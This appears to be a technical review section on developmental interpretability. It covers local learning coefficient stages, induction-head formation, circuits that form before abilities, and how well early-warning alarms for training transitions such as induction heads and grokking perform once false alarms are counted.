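Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of learning in a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in many of its solutions the arrow tips form a regular polygon. The pentagon leaves out one input and has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069. The hexagon represents all six and has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The hexagon's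 LLC is 1.5 higher because it fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds 1/2. These are the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a constant that goes with it.

The Bayesian learner jumped between polygons as the free energy formula predicted. The same polygons shaped training under gradient descent, where the network moved from simple solutions with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss. Each sudden drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They conjecture that a Bayesian transition lies behind each sudden transition in gradient descent. This is plausible because the two processes share solutions, but those solutions don't show at which step gradient descent will jump, and the LLC in these runs rose as the loss dropped, not before.

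### Stages in two small transformers

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's mechanisms form during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* compares studying finished models to an autopsy and argues that studying training could let developers detect precursors of unsafe cognition and intervene. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad review of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the match between changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) and known events in training as the field's central empirical result. Hoogland and colleagues, some of whom work at the research organisation Timaeus, found this match.

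They trained two transformers. One was a language model with about 3.4 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, trained on roughly 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The other had 51,717 parameters and was trained for 500,000 steps on a regression task. Each input contained up to eight noisy examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model had to infer the rule to predict the next answer.

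Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the slope was zero or close to it, which gave five stages for each model. They looked for what had changed in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
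| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Began to use the position of tokens; learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed; the model began to learn from its context |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best answer that ignores the examples |
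| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Became worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found |

Learning from context means that a model predicts better when it has more earlier text. Hoogland and colleagues measured it in the language model by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, so a more negative score means more learning from context.

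The stages were fairly consistent across training runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model with five different seeds, and the first four stages appeared every time. The regression model's five stages also appeared in all five of its runs. Standard measures of curvature did worse than the LLC. In the regression model, they revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages.

### Whether the LLC moved first

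Hoogland and colleagues describe the changes in the LLC and in the models as coinciding, and for most stages the data don't support a stronger claim. The language model's predictions from token pairs, for example, were best around step 900, when the first stage ended. Several other stages last thousands of steps, so if the LLC and an ability both change between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the stage division doesn't show which changed first.

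The clearest candidate for an early signal is a fall in the language model's LLC between steps 6,500 and 8,500. In the next stage, the model formed its induction heads and began to learn from context. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model for comparison, and its LLC fell similarly between steps 400 and 900. At step 900, that model began to use token positions and improve suddenly on common sequences. In both models, the fall came before a noticeable bump in the loss. If a monitor could have recognised the fall as soon as it began, it would have given about 2,000 steps of warning in the larger model and 500 in the smaller one, or 4% and 1% of training.

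However, a falling LLC did not always mean the same thing. Barez and colleagues report that one-layer models normally never acquire the learning from context that induction heads provide. Treating a falling LLC as a sign of induction heads would therefore have raised a false alarm in the one-layer model. The regression model's LLC also fell over the two stages in which the model got worse on unusually large inputs. The free energy argument does little to explain a falling LLC, because its standard transitions involve a rise. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that weights shrinking to zero may explain part of the regression model's fall, but they say there is still no full theoretical account.

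Hoogland and colleagues' method of marking stages would need to change before anyone could use it for warnings. They smoothed the curve of the local learning coefficient after training, so a boundary's position can depend on later checkpoints. Anyone monitoring a run would also have to decide whether a pause in the curve was a real plateau or noise. The number of boundaries depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero the slope must be to count as a plateau. In three of the five language-model runs, the method split the final stage into more stages. If each boundary counted as an alarm, the extra ones would be false alarms unless they mark changes that nobody has found. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from these extra boundaries because the estimates are noisy late in training.

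A sign other than the LLC appeared well before the behaviour. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the second-layer heads of the future induction circuit began to read from the part of the model's internal state that the circuit's first-layer heads write to. Hoogland and colleagues found this in the heads' weights before the circuit had measurably changed the model's outputs or attention patterns, but they knew which heads to examine because they had seen what those heads later became.

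### Individual heads and reinforcement learning

A single LLC for the whole network can't show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces a version that measures one component at a time, on any chosen dataset. In two-layer language models of the same kind, the curves for different attention heads started out similar, then diverged according to the type of head. According to Barez and colleagues, heads with higher values tended to memorise more of the common token combinations, while heads with lower values followed simple procedures, such as induction or matching brackets.

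This could reduce the need to name an ability in advance, because researchers don't have to specify a type of head before they start. In principle, they could also calculate the coefficient on texts about a subject of concern, such as chemistry. But the types of head become clear only as their curves diverge, and an observer would still have to know which kind of curve leads to which ability. Barez and colleagues add that the estimates take a lot of compute and that researchers have tried the approach only on toy models.

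*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy argument to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. The theory predicts that training moves in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

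They tested this by training an agent to find cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply while the estimated local learning coefficient rose rapidly.

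The theory correctly predicted the direction of change, but not when each phase would end or what the next policy would be. The rise in the LLC showed that the policy had become more complex, without showing whether the agent was now heading for the corner or the cheese. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the Bayesian theory and the stages seen in ordinary network training is still a conjecture.

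### Testing the LLC as a forecast

Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective". Researchers detect transitions after training and match them to events they already know about, and according to the review, nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens. A broad review could have missed a recent experiment, so its claim that nobody has done so is less certain than its description of existing work. Hoogland and colleagues' methods fit that description well. They tuned the sampler on a final checkpoint, smoothed the curve after the run and looked for abilities to match the stages they had found.

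The LLC might still work as a forecast. The falls in the two language models suggest a rule to test, that a drop in the LLC comes before a bump in the loss. Researchers could fix the sampler's settings and the size of the drop on a few runs, then apply the rule to new seeds, using only the checkpoints available at each moment. They would also need to test one-layer models, in which any warning of induction heads would be false, and compare the results with alarms based on the loss alone, which takes almost no compute to monitor. Hoogland and colleagues' repeat runs took about 3.5 TPU hours each for training and LLC estimates together, so a hundred such runs would take around 350.

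## Do the circuits behind an ability form before the ability appears?

Parts of a circuit can form before the ability that depends on them, at least in small models. In the best-studied example, the induction circuit, one component can form early, but the completed circuit and the ability appear at nearly the same time. An observer would learn more from an early component than from a change in the local learning coefficient, because someone who recognises half of a known circuit also knows which ability to expect.

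### How the induction circuit works

Given the text "Marta Quist sold the boat. Marta", with each word as one token, a model with an induction head tends to predict "Quist" next, even if that name never occurred in its training data.

Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. It attends most to the positions whose keys match best and copies information from them.

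The previous-token head is in the earlier layer. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies which token is there. The position of "Quist" then holds the information that its own token is "Quist" and that the one before it was "Marta".

The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Marta", its query represents "Marta", and the key at each earlier position represents the token just before that position, which the earlier head recorded. The query best matches the key at "Quist", because "Marta" came just before it. The induction head attends to that position and raises the score of "Quist" as the next token.

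Without the previous-token head, the position of "Quist" would hold no information about "Marta". A search for "Marta" would match the first "Marta", and copying from there would give "Marta Marta". Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the induction head must be in a later layer to use the previous-token head's output. This is why ordinary one-layer models don't form induction heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this dependence by changing the architecture. In their modified models, the key at each position $j$ is a mixture of its own key and the key before it:

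$$k_j'=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the share $s$, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The mixture supplies the previous-token information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models became much better at learning from context, and two-layer models improved earlier than usual. The lack of this information was therefore part of what had delayed the two-layer models, so the previous-token head is a reasonable component to watch. Previous-token heads formed one stage before induction heads in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, and Howe's forecasts also rely on previous-token heads.

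Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another version of this circuit in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this version, the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. A monitor that looked only for previous-token heads would miss it.

### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers over the course of training. The largest had 13 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they showed each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention each head paid to the right place. If the sequence has $n$ tokens and $a(i,j)$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the prefix-matching score is

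$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}a(i,\,i-n+1)$$

Position $i-n+1$ comes just after the earlier copy of the current token. Random tokens prevent the model from relying on word pairs it has learned. The score needs only the current checkpoint, so developers could compute it during training.

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the large models (1–2% of training) and between about 1 and 3 billion in the small ones. During the same period, the models became much better at learning from context. The gap between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training in models of every size.

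The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve, the only one, where loss briefly fell more steeply than before or after. Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump, and found two changes that an induction head would produce. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

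The best evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is that removing them from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all learning from context. Olsson and colleagues didn't run this test on the large models, where the evidence is mainly timing. They acknowledge that something else could explain the timing. For example, the model could be learning to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once.

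The timing evidence for large models is also coarse. Olsson and colleagues saved only about 15 snapshots of each, at steps that doubled. For most of these models, one snapshot came at 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so most of the transition fell between the two. They saved the small models about every 50 million tokens, or about 40 times over the same span, and there too the heads and the ability developed together. The prefix-matching score therefore rises at the same time as the ability to learn from context, not before it.

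### Predicting when induction heads form

Developers can estimate when induction heads will form before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models:

$$U\approx\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

$U$ is the number of training steps before the heads begin to form, $B$ is the number of text sequences in each batch, and $C$ is the length of each sequence in tokens. For Pythia, with a batch of 1,024 and a length of 2,048, the formula gives about 400 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. The formula leaves out model size because size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. However, all the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch size and sequence length, so other batch sizes and lengths are untested at that scale.

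When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and used it to predict the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Individual predictions can still be far off. For a batch of 128 and a length of 1,024, the formula predicts about 1,300 steps, but three runs with different seeds averaged about 970. For a batch of 16 and a length of 2,048, it predicts about 1,800, but the average was about 2,900. The seed had little effect, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 2% to 16% across six settings.

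Aoyama and colleagues also found that whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the training data. They generated text from the statistics of real word pairs and varied how often a token had already occurred in the same sequence (frequency) and how often such a token was followed by the same token as before (reliability). When 10% of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30%. When reliability was 10%, they didn't form even if 90% of the tokens were repeats. They also didn't form when the training data was ordinary text in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. Researchers could use runs like these to measure false-alarm rates.

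This forecast has the longest possible lead time because it needs no signal from the run. But Aoyama and colleagues had to observe the transition in dozens of models to fit the formula, so nobody could fit one for an ability that no model has yet acquired.

Their data also show how the choice of score can make a circuit appear to form first. They measured the ability to complete a repeated sequence in two ways: accuracy, which counts only cases where the right token is the model's top guess, and the average rank of the right token among all 50,257 in the vocabulary. A token can climb from last place to second without any effect on accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each measure, and these imply the following starting points, in training steps:

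| Measure | Batch 16, length 128 | Batch 1,024, length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Head attends to the right position | 10,400 | 410 |
| Average rank of the right token improves | 9,000 | 320 |
| Accuracy improves | 48,000 | 450 |

With the small batch, the head seems to form almost 38,000 steps (about 8% of the run) before the ability if the ability is measured by accuracy, but it has no lead if the ability is measured by rank. With the large batch, all the gaps are too small for the fits to establish which came first.

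### Grammar and facts

Grammar is an example other than induction where the structure formed before the ability. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads abruptly began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and accuracy on grammar tests rose afterwards. Linguists had already catalogued these relations, so the researchers knew what to look for in the heads without first working out how a finished model handles grammar. However, each answer is marked either right or wrong when measuring accuracy, so part of the delay could have the same cause as the delay in Aoyama and colleagues' accuracy figures.

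That explanation doesn't work for the results in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), because Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used the loss, which reflects even small improvements. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The test biographies described the same people in new wording, so the model couldn't succeed by remembering whole sentences.

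The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed level at the lowest value possible without information about individuals. It began to learn where each person was born only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

When a model recalls a fact about a person, attention in the early layers gathers the parts of the name at the name's last token. Later layers retrieve what the network has stored about that person, and attention near the end brings the relevant fact to the position where the model makes its prediction. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the plateau lasts until this last connection forms. When the model predicts the wrong birthplace, training adjusts the weights that carried information to that prediction. If little of that information came from the name, most of the correction goes to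 irrelevant words.

To test this, they saved checkpoints of a reference model at many points in its training. They then trained new models from scratch, forcing each one to use the attention patterns from a single checkpoint throughout. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau of their own. The useful attention patterns had therefore developed while the reference model's loss stayed level.

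A monitor could track this development by measuring how strongly the model attends to the name when it is about to state a fact. This attention was low at the start of training, while the model was learning general frequencies, and then rose throughout the plateau. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning than those of an untrained model, so someone who checked only then could have concluded that the model was moving away from the ability.

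This is the clearest case of a circuit forming before its ability, although the data are artificial and the model is small. The measurement also requires knowing which tokens are names, and a rising curve alone doesn't show when the plateau will end. In this experiment, the number of people would help estimate that, but the estimate would have to account for how often each person appears, because the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

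### Abilities that arrive with their attention patterns

In Pythia, attention patterns and abilities seem to appear together. Besides the copying task, Baherwani and colleagues tested three other skills: repeating a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out whether a sentence should name John or Mary next. In all four tasks, the probability of the right answer jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, and relevant attention patterns changed between the same two checkpoints. In the John and Mary task, for example, one head attended heavily to "John" before the jump and moved most of that attention to "Mary", the right answer, afterwards.

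The timing again depended on model size and seed. At about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), models trained from most seeds still often lacked the John and Mary skill. Even small models learned to repeat a word early in training.

The transplant experiment tested whether attention was what the earlier checkpoint lacked. A head's output is its attention pattern $S$ multiplied by its values $V$, which carry the information it copies. The researchers ran the earlier checkpoint but replaced $S$ with the pattern from the later one:

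$$\text{output}=S_{\text{later}}\,V_{\text{earlier}}$$

They changed nothing else and did no further training. They first transplanted one head's pattern at a time and ranked the heads by how much each transplant raised the probability of the right token. Then they transplanted the top heads' patterns together, leaving out heads that had only shifted attention to the first token. The more heads they included, up to 16, the more of the ability appeared. No single head was enough, since copying, for example, needed both a previous-token pattern and a pattern that pointed to the token to copy.

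The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use these patterns, even though it hadn't learned to produce them. This hidden progress is limited, because a transplanted pattern can point directly at the answer. The experiment may show only that the model could copy a token once something else had located it.

Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens of training, which is almost as long as the whole window in which induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models. If an attention pattern and an ability both appear between two checkpoints, we can't tell which came first. A pattern that formed 300 steps before the ability would usually seem to appear at the same time.

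Measuring both the attention patterns and the abilities every ten training steps could show whether the patterns appear first. Baherwani and colleagues tested the abilities that often in some 160-million-parameter models they trained themselves, but they did not report when the attention patterns appeared.

Those runs used Pythia's settings, under which induction heads should start forming at about step 400, according to Aoyama and colleagues' formula. Yet none of the models had learned the copying task by step 5,000, when training stopped. Baherwani and colleagues suspect a change in the training data was responsible. If the formula holds for these runs, the models had induction heads for thousands of steps without being able to copy that string. An alarm based on induction heads would have come very early and would not have indicated when copying would follow. It might also have been a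 false alarm for the smaller Pythia models that never learned to copy.

### Knowing which circuit to watch

Like Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, circuit monitoring usually requires first analyzing a model that already has the ability. Researchers can then look for the same components in the next model, but this helps only if the ability works the same way there. GPT-2's alternative induction mechanism shows that it may not. Even within one model, the circuit can vary from example to example. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues identified the 16 most important heads for each of several strings in the copying task. When they compared two strings, on average only 23% of the heads in either set were in both, compared with about 5% by chance.

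A known circuit may also support skills other than the one researchers used to identify it. In Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that passed the random-token test also matched words across English, French and German. Another, tested on phrases from four made-up categories, placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. Seeing these heads form would have given researchers reason to expect copying, but little reason to expect translation.

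Research on circuits still depends heavily on one example, induction heads. Barez and colleagues use them as the case study in three parts of their review, on features, circuits and learning dynamics.

These studies identify precursors of copying, grammar and factual recall, but none of deception, breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. The closest to an ability of concern is learning from context, which Olsson and colleagues consider relevant to safety because a model's behaviour can change during use without further training. The previous-token head is a precursor of that ability in some models. In large models, though, learning from context appears in the first 1–2% of training, so developers would be warned only of an ability they already expect every new model to have. Zucchet and colleagues' models also began to make confident false statements about unfamiliar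 people as soon as they learned facts about familiar ones, so rising attention to names would precede that fault as well.

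## How well do alarms perform when false alarms are counted?

Alarms often look much weaker once researchers count false alarms, which they can't do in many studies because every run reaches the transition. An alarm for induction heads has the best record so far. Howe tested this alarm on training runs designed so that the ability could not form.

### Rare transitions and false alarms

Suppose developers monitor 1,000 cases, each of which is one ability in one training run, and 20 of them contain a transition. An alarm that catches 80% of transitions sounds in 16 of those 20 cases. If it also sounds in half of the other 980 cases, it adds 490 false alarms, and only 16 of the 506 alarms (about 3%) are correct. If it sounds in 5% of the other cases, it adds 49 false alarms, and about 25% of the alarms are correct.

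In general, if $p$ is the share of cases with a transition, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.6%.

The 20 in 1,000 figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real proportion for dangerous abilities. If half of the cases contained a transition, even the alarm with a 50% false-alarm rate would be right about 62% of the times it went off. An alarm can look good in an experiment with many transitions and still be nearly useless where they are rare.

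The false-alarm rate also has to cover a whole run, not just a single check. An alarm with a 1% chance of misfiring at each check has a 63% chance of misfiring at least once in 100 checks, if the errors are independent. De Negri and colleagues, who studied failures within a response, avoid this problem by measuring the share of healthy responses in which the alarm sounds at any point.

### Studies without a false-alarm rate

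*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes an alarm for grokking based on how a network represents its inputs internally. It compares the distance between groups of inputs with different answers to the spread within each group. In eight runs with different seeds, the alarm sounded an average of 950 steps before grokking. All eight runs grokked, so they give no information about false alarms. The alarm can't sound before step 3,000, because it compares each measurement with one taken at that step. When Golwala trained on 40% of the examples instead of 30%, the network grokked at step 3,000 and the alarm sounded 500 steps later.

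Some researchers have included runs that don't grok. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, measured how disturbances spread through a network's gradients and found that, 100 to 200 epochs before the transition, runs that grok diverged from runs that don't. But the measure is a slope fitted across networks of several sizes, so it can't provide an alarm for a single run.

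*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) also shows why control runs matter. During grokking, changes in a geometric measure correlated strongly with changes in test accuracy (−0.80), but most of that correlation came from weight decay shrinking the network's internal features. Correcting for this reduced the correlation to −0.33, and the measure did not significantly predict later accuracy.

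### A detector with a 50% false-alarm rate

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) reported both false alarms and lead time in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 97. Every two steps, they recorded the log probability each network gave the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. They summarised these 100 values with 19 quantiles, such as the value that 5% of them fall below.

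They then divided training into windows of 500 steps. In each window, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next quantiles from recent ones, and used it to retrace the whole window from its starting point. The signal is the error of this reconstruction, relative to the size of the measurements:

$$\text{residual}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t\lVert\text{observed}_t-\text{retraced}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert\text{observed}_t\rVert^2}}$$

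A large residual means that the network's predictions are changing in ways the simple rule doesn't capture. The signal seems to reflect a real instability, since the same amount of noise in the weights disturbed accuracy about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones.

The main alarm sounds when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose these values by rule of thumb and tested them on 17 runs with new seeds, of which 5 grokked within 6,000 steps. They also tried alarms that a single window could trigger.

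| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs caught in time | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% | not reported |

Since 29% of the runs grokked, an alarm that sounded in every run would have been right 29% of the time. The main alarm does only slightly better. If 2% of cases contained a transition, as in the example above, this alarm would be right about 3% of the time.

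Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run gets a higher value than a randomly chosen run that doesn't grok, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With 5 grokking runs and 12 others, there are 60 pairs, and 0.93 corresponds to ranking 56 of them correctly.

The ranking score can't describe the early alarms in the table. An alarm that catches 40% of transitions at a false-alarm rate of 25% catches at most 40% at any stricter threshold and at most 100% at any looser one, so its ranking score is at most $0.25\times0.40+0.75\times1=0.85$. The mismatch probably arises because the ranking score also counts high residuals after the transition, while the detection rate counts only alarms that came before it. De Negri and colleagues found the same effect in monitors of language-model output. When they kept only the highest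 score in each response, the ranking stayed the same, but almost all the early warnings disappeared.

The lead time is uncertain too. The median of 1,068 steps comes from four alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 142 to 2,426. In the fifth grokking run, the alarm came after the transition, and including that run lowers the median to 574 steps. Wang and colleagues date the transition to the first step with 99% test accuracy, so part of the lead time may come after accuracy has started to rise.

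On 16 runs with another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and missed all 5 grokking transitions. Across both sets, it caught 4 of 10 transitions and raised false alarms in 6 of the 23 runs without a transition. Based on the first set alone, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 21% to 79%.

Some of the false alarms may have been very early rather than wrong. Wang and colleagues stopped training at 6,000 steps, and some of their runs without weight decay generalise only after 500,000. But a warning that early doesn't help predict when a model will generalise.

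### Forecasting induction heads in 30 runs

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Each token in the language depends mostly on the one before it, but passages also repeat at varying distances, which rewards copying from context, as induction heads do. Howe tested each model on repeated random sequences and dated the transition to the point where the model's advantage from the repetition reached 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. At 2 nats, the model gives the right token about seven times the probability it would have without the repetition.

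The alarm uses the previous-token head, which the induction head depends on. It sounds when a first-layer head reaches 0.10 on a score for attention to the previous token. It sounded before the transition in all 30 runs, by 825 to 1,125 steps. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the transition. The rule based on the loss had the same rank correlation with the transition times (0.977), but its median lead was 50 steps. Its worst alarm came 25 steps late, even though Howe had chosen the rule's threshold with hindsight to make it perform as well as possible. The models' slight copying ability before the jump had no relation to when the jump occurred.

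To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how much the delay varied. The resulting forecast places the transition 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the transition fell within that range in all of the other 15 runs.

The alarm mainly improves precision rather than warning time, narrowing the range in which the transition is expected from 1,750 steps to 300. All 30 transitions came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who had seen these runs could have predicted that range for the next run before it started. Aoyama and colleagues' formula also predicts, before training, when the transition will come, but it gives the same time for every seed.

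### Runs in which the ability can't form

To measure false alarms, Howe trained another 15 models that could not learn to copy from context. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, and the other five had only one layer. The alarm didn't sound in any of the 15. More training could not have produced the ability in these models, whereas it might have in the runs Wang and colleagues studied.

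Howe then specified the alarm and the forecast interval in a public record before testing them on new runs with different settings. Before the test with a new learning rate, Howe replaced the interval, for reasons explained below.

| What changed | Transitions inside the forecast interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
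| New learning rate, revised interval | 5 of 5 | none |

These blocked runs were an easy test for the alarm, because removing the repetition removed the early sign as well as the ability. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition and cause false alarms. They didn't form, because in these languages attending to the previous token was useful only for copying.

Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so previous-token heads are useful whether or not anything repeats. The alarm misfired in all 10 blocked runs, at steps 650 to 4,400. Ordinary text is probably closer to this language, since two words usually predict the next one better than one word does. The simple alarm would therefore likely misfire on a real language model.

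A combined alarm, which sounds only when a previous-token head and the first measurable copying are present in the same evaluation, solved the problem. Howe had specified it before training the models. It gave no false alarms in either the 10 blocked runs of the trap language or the 10 runs of the original language without repetition. In the 10 trap-language runs that did learn to copy, it sounded a median of 1,900 steps early, and the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs learned to copy. Neither signal would have been enough alone, since early copying also produced brief false alarms in 2 of these 10 runs.

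However, the combined alarm requires a test that can detect the ability while it is still very weak, so it can't cover abilities that nobody expects.

The simple alarm misfired in every blocked run in the trap language and in no blocked run in the ordinary artificial languages. Its overall false-alarm rate therefore depends almost entirely on the share of blocked runs that use the trap language. A rate measured on blocked runs is useful only if those runs include the conditions likely to cause false alarms in practice.

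### A delay that grows with training time

The 975-step delay between alarm and transition was specific to the original training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay grew by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size increased it by a factor of 2.35. The forecast interval had held in the earlier tests because those tests hardly changed how long the models took to learn.

Howe then found a more stable pattern. Across 80 runs with different languages and settings, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time to the transition. Half of the runs were between 0.825 and 0.865, and all were between 0.739 and 0.898. This suggests a forecast of

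$$t_{\text{transition}}\approx1.19\times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. Because Howe found the pattern after seeing the data, it needed a new test. The revised interval was correct in all five new runs at a learning rate that Howe hadn't used before, with actual values between 1.16 and 1.23.

The transition times in these 80 runs varied threefold, and the alarm times varied with them. This makes the alarm more informative than Xu's commutator defect, which crossed its threshold early in both fast and slow runs. But the revised interval is much wider than the original. For an alarm at step 5,500, it extends from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That is nearly as wide as the spread of all 30 transitions in the first experiment, so a developer who already had runs with the same settings would learn little from it.

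Howe has no tested explanation for why the alarm comes at this fraction. One hypothesis is that copying competes with other things the model could learn, which would delay the alarm and the transition by the same factor. The fraction may differ for other abilities or network designs.

### Published checkpoints of larger models

Howe also looked for previous-token heads in language models that other people had trained. In five series of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million parameters, previous-token heads had formed by about 1.1 billion training tokens, when copying was still almost absent. Copying appeared at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The same order held in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The newer generation had previous-token heads at 1 billion tokens but could not copy until the next checkpoint, at 21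 billion.

These checkpoints show the order of events in realistic models, which is evidence that the early sign isn't limited to artificial languages. They can't show a precise lead time, because the transition could have happened anywhere in a gap of up to 20 billion tokens. For some models, the first public checkpoint comes too late to show the transition at all. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that OLMoE, another Allen Institute model, already had induction heads at its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

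Xu's results also make it harder to choose which heads to monitor. Of the heads that were induction heads either early in training or at the end, only about a third were induction heads at both points. Some strong early heads lost that role, and others took it on later. A monitor that tracked only the heads important in the finished model could therefore miss many of those that first produced the ability.

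Howe argues that public models can't test forecasts for individual runs because each configuration has only one run. That is true of the series Howe used, but the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied have ten seeds per configuration. The runs that never learned to copy could serve as natural controls in a test of false alarms. Loss alone would probably not distinguish them from the successful runs, because models of the same size all reached a similar training loss, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article about those models. The checkpoints are too far apart to time an alarm precisely but may be close enough to count how often it sounds.

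### Failures on grokking

These methods had been much less successful on the 466 grokking runs Howe used to develop them. Some runs used modular arithmetic and others used images of handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe deliberately changed the timing of grokking, by up to a factor of about 100.

On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several signals initially gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking, with no false alarms in runs that had settled on the wrong structure. But Howe had fitted it on ordinary runs, and it lost its advantage on runs with altered training. It relied partly on weight size to avoid false alarms, and the alterations changed how weight size related to grokking. A simpler measure of the network's internal structure still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps on the altered runs, but it was more likely to give false alarms elsewhere.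 Adding a limit on weight size, which Howe took from earlier experiments rather than the new data, gave a lead of 12,400 steps.

Tuning an alarm to stay quiet on familiar runs may make it miss transitions when the training method changes. The thresholds didn't carry over between arithmetic and images in either direction.

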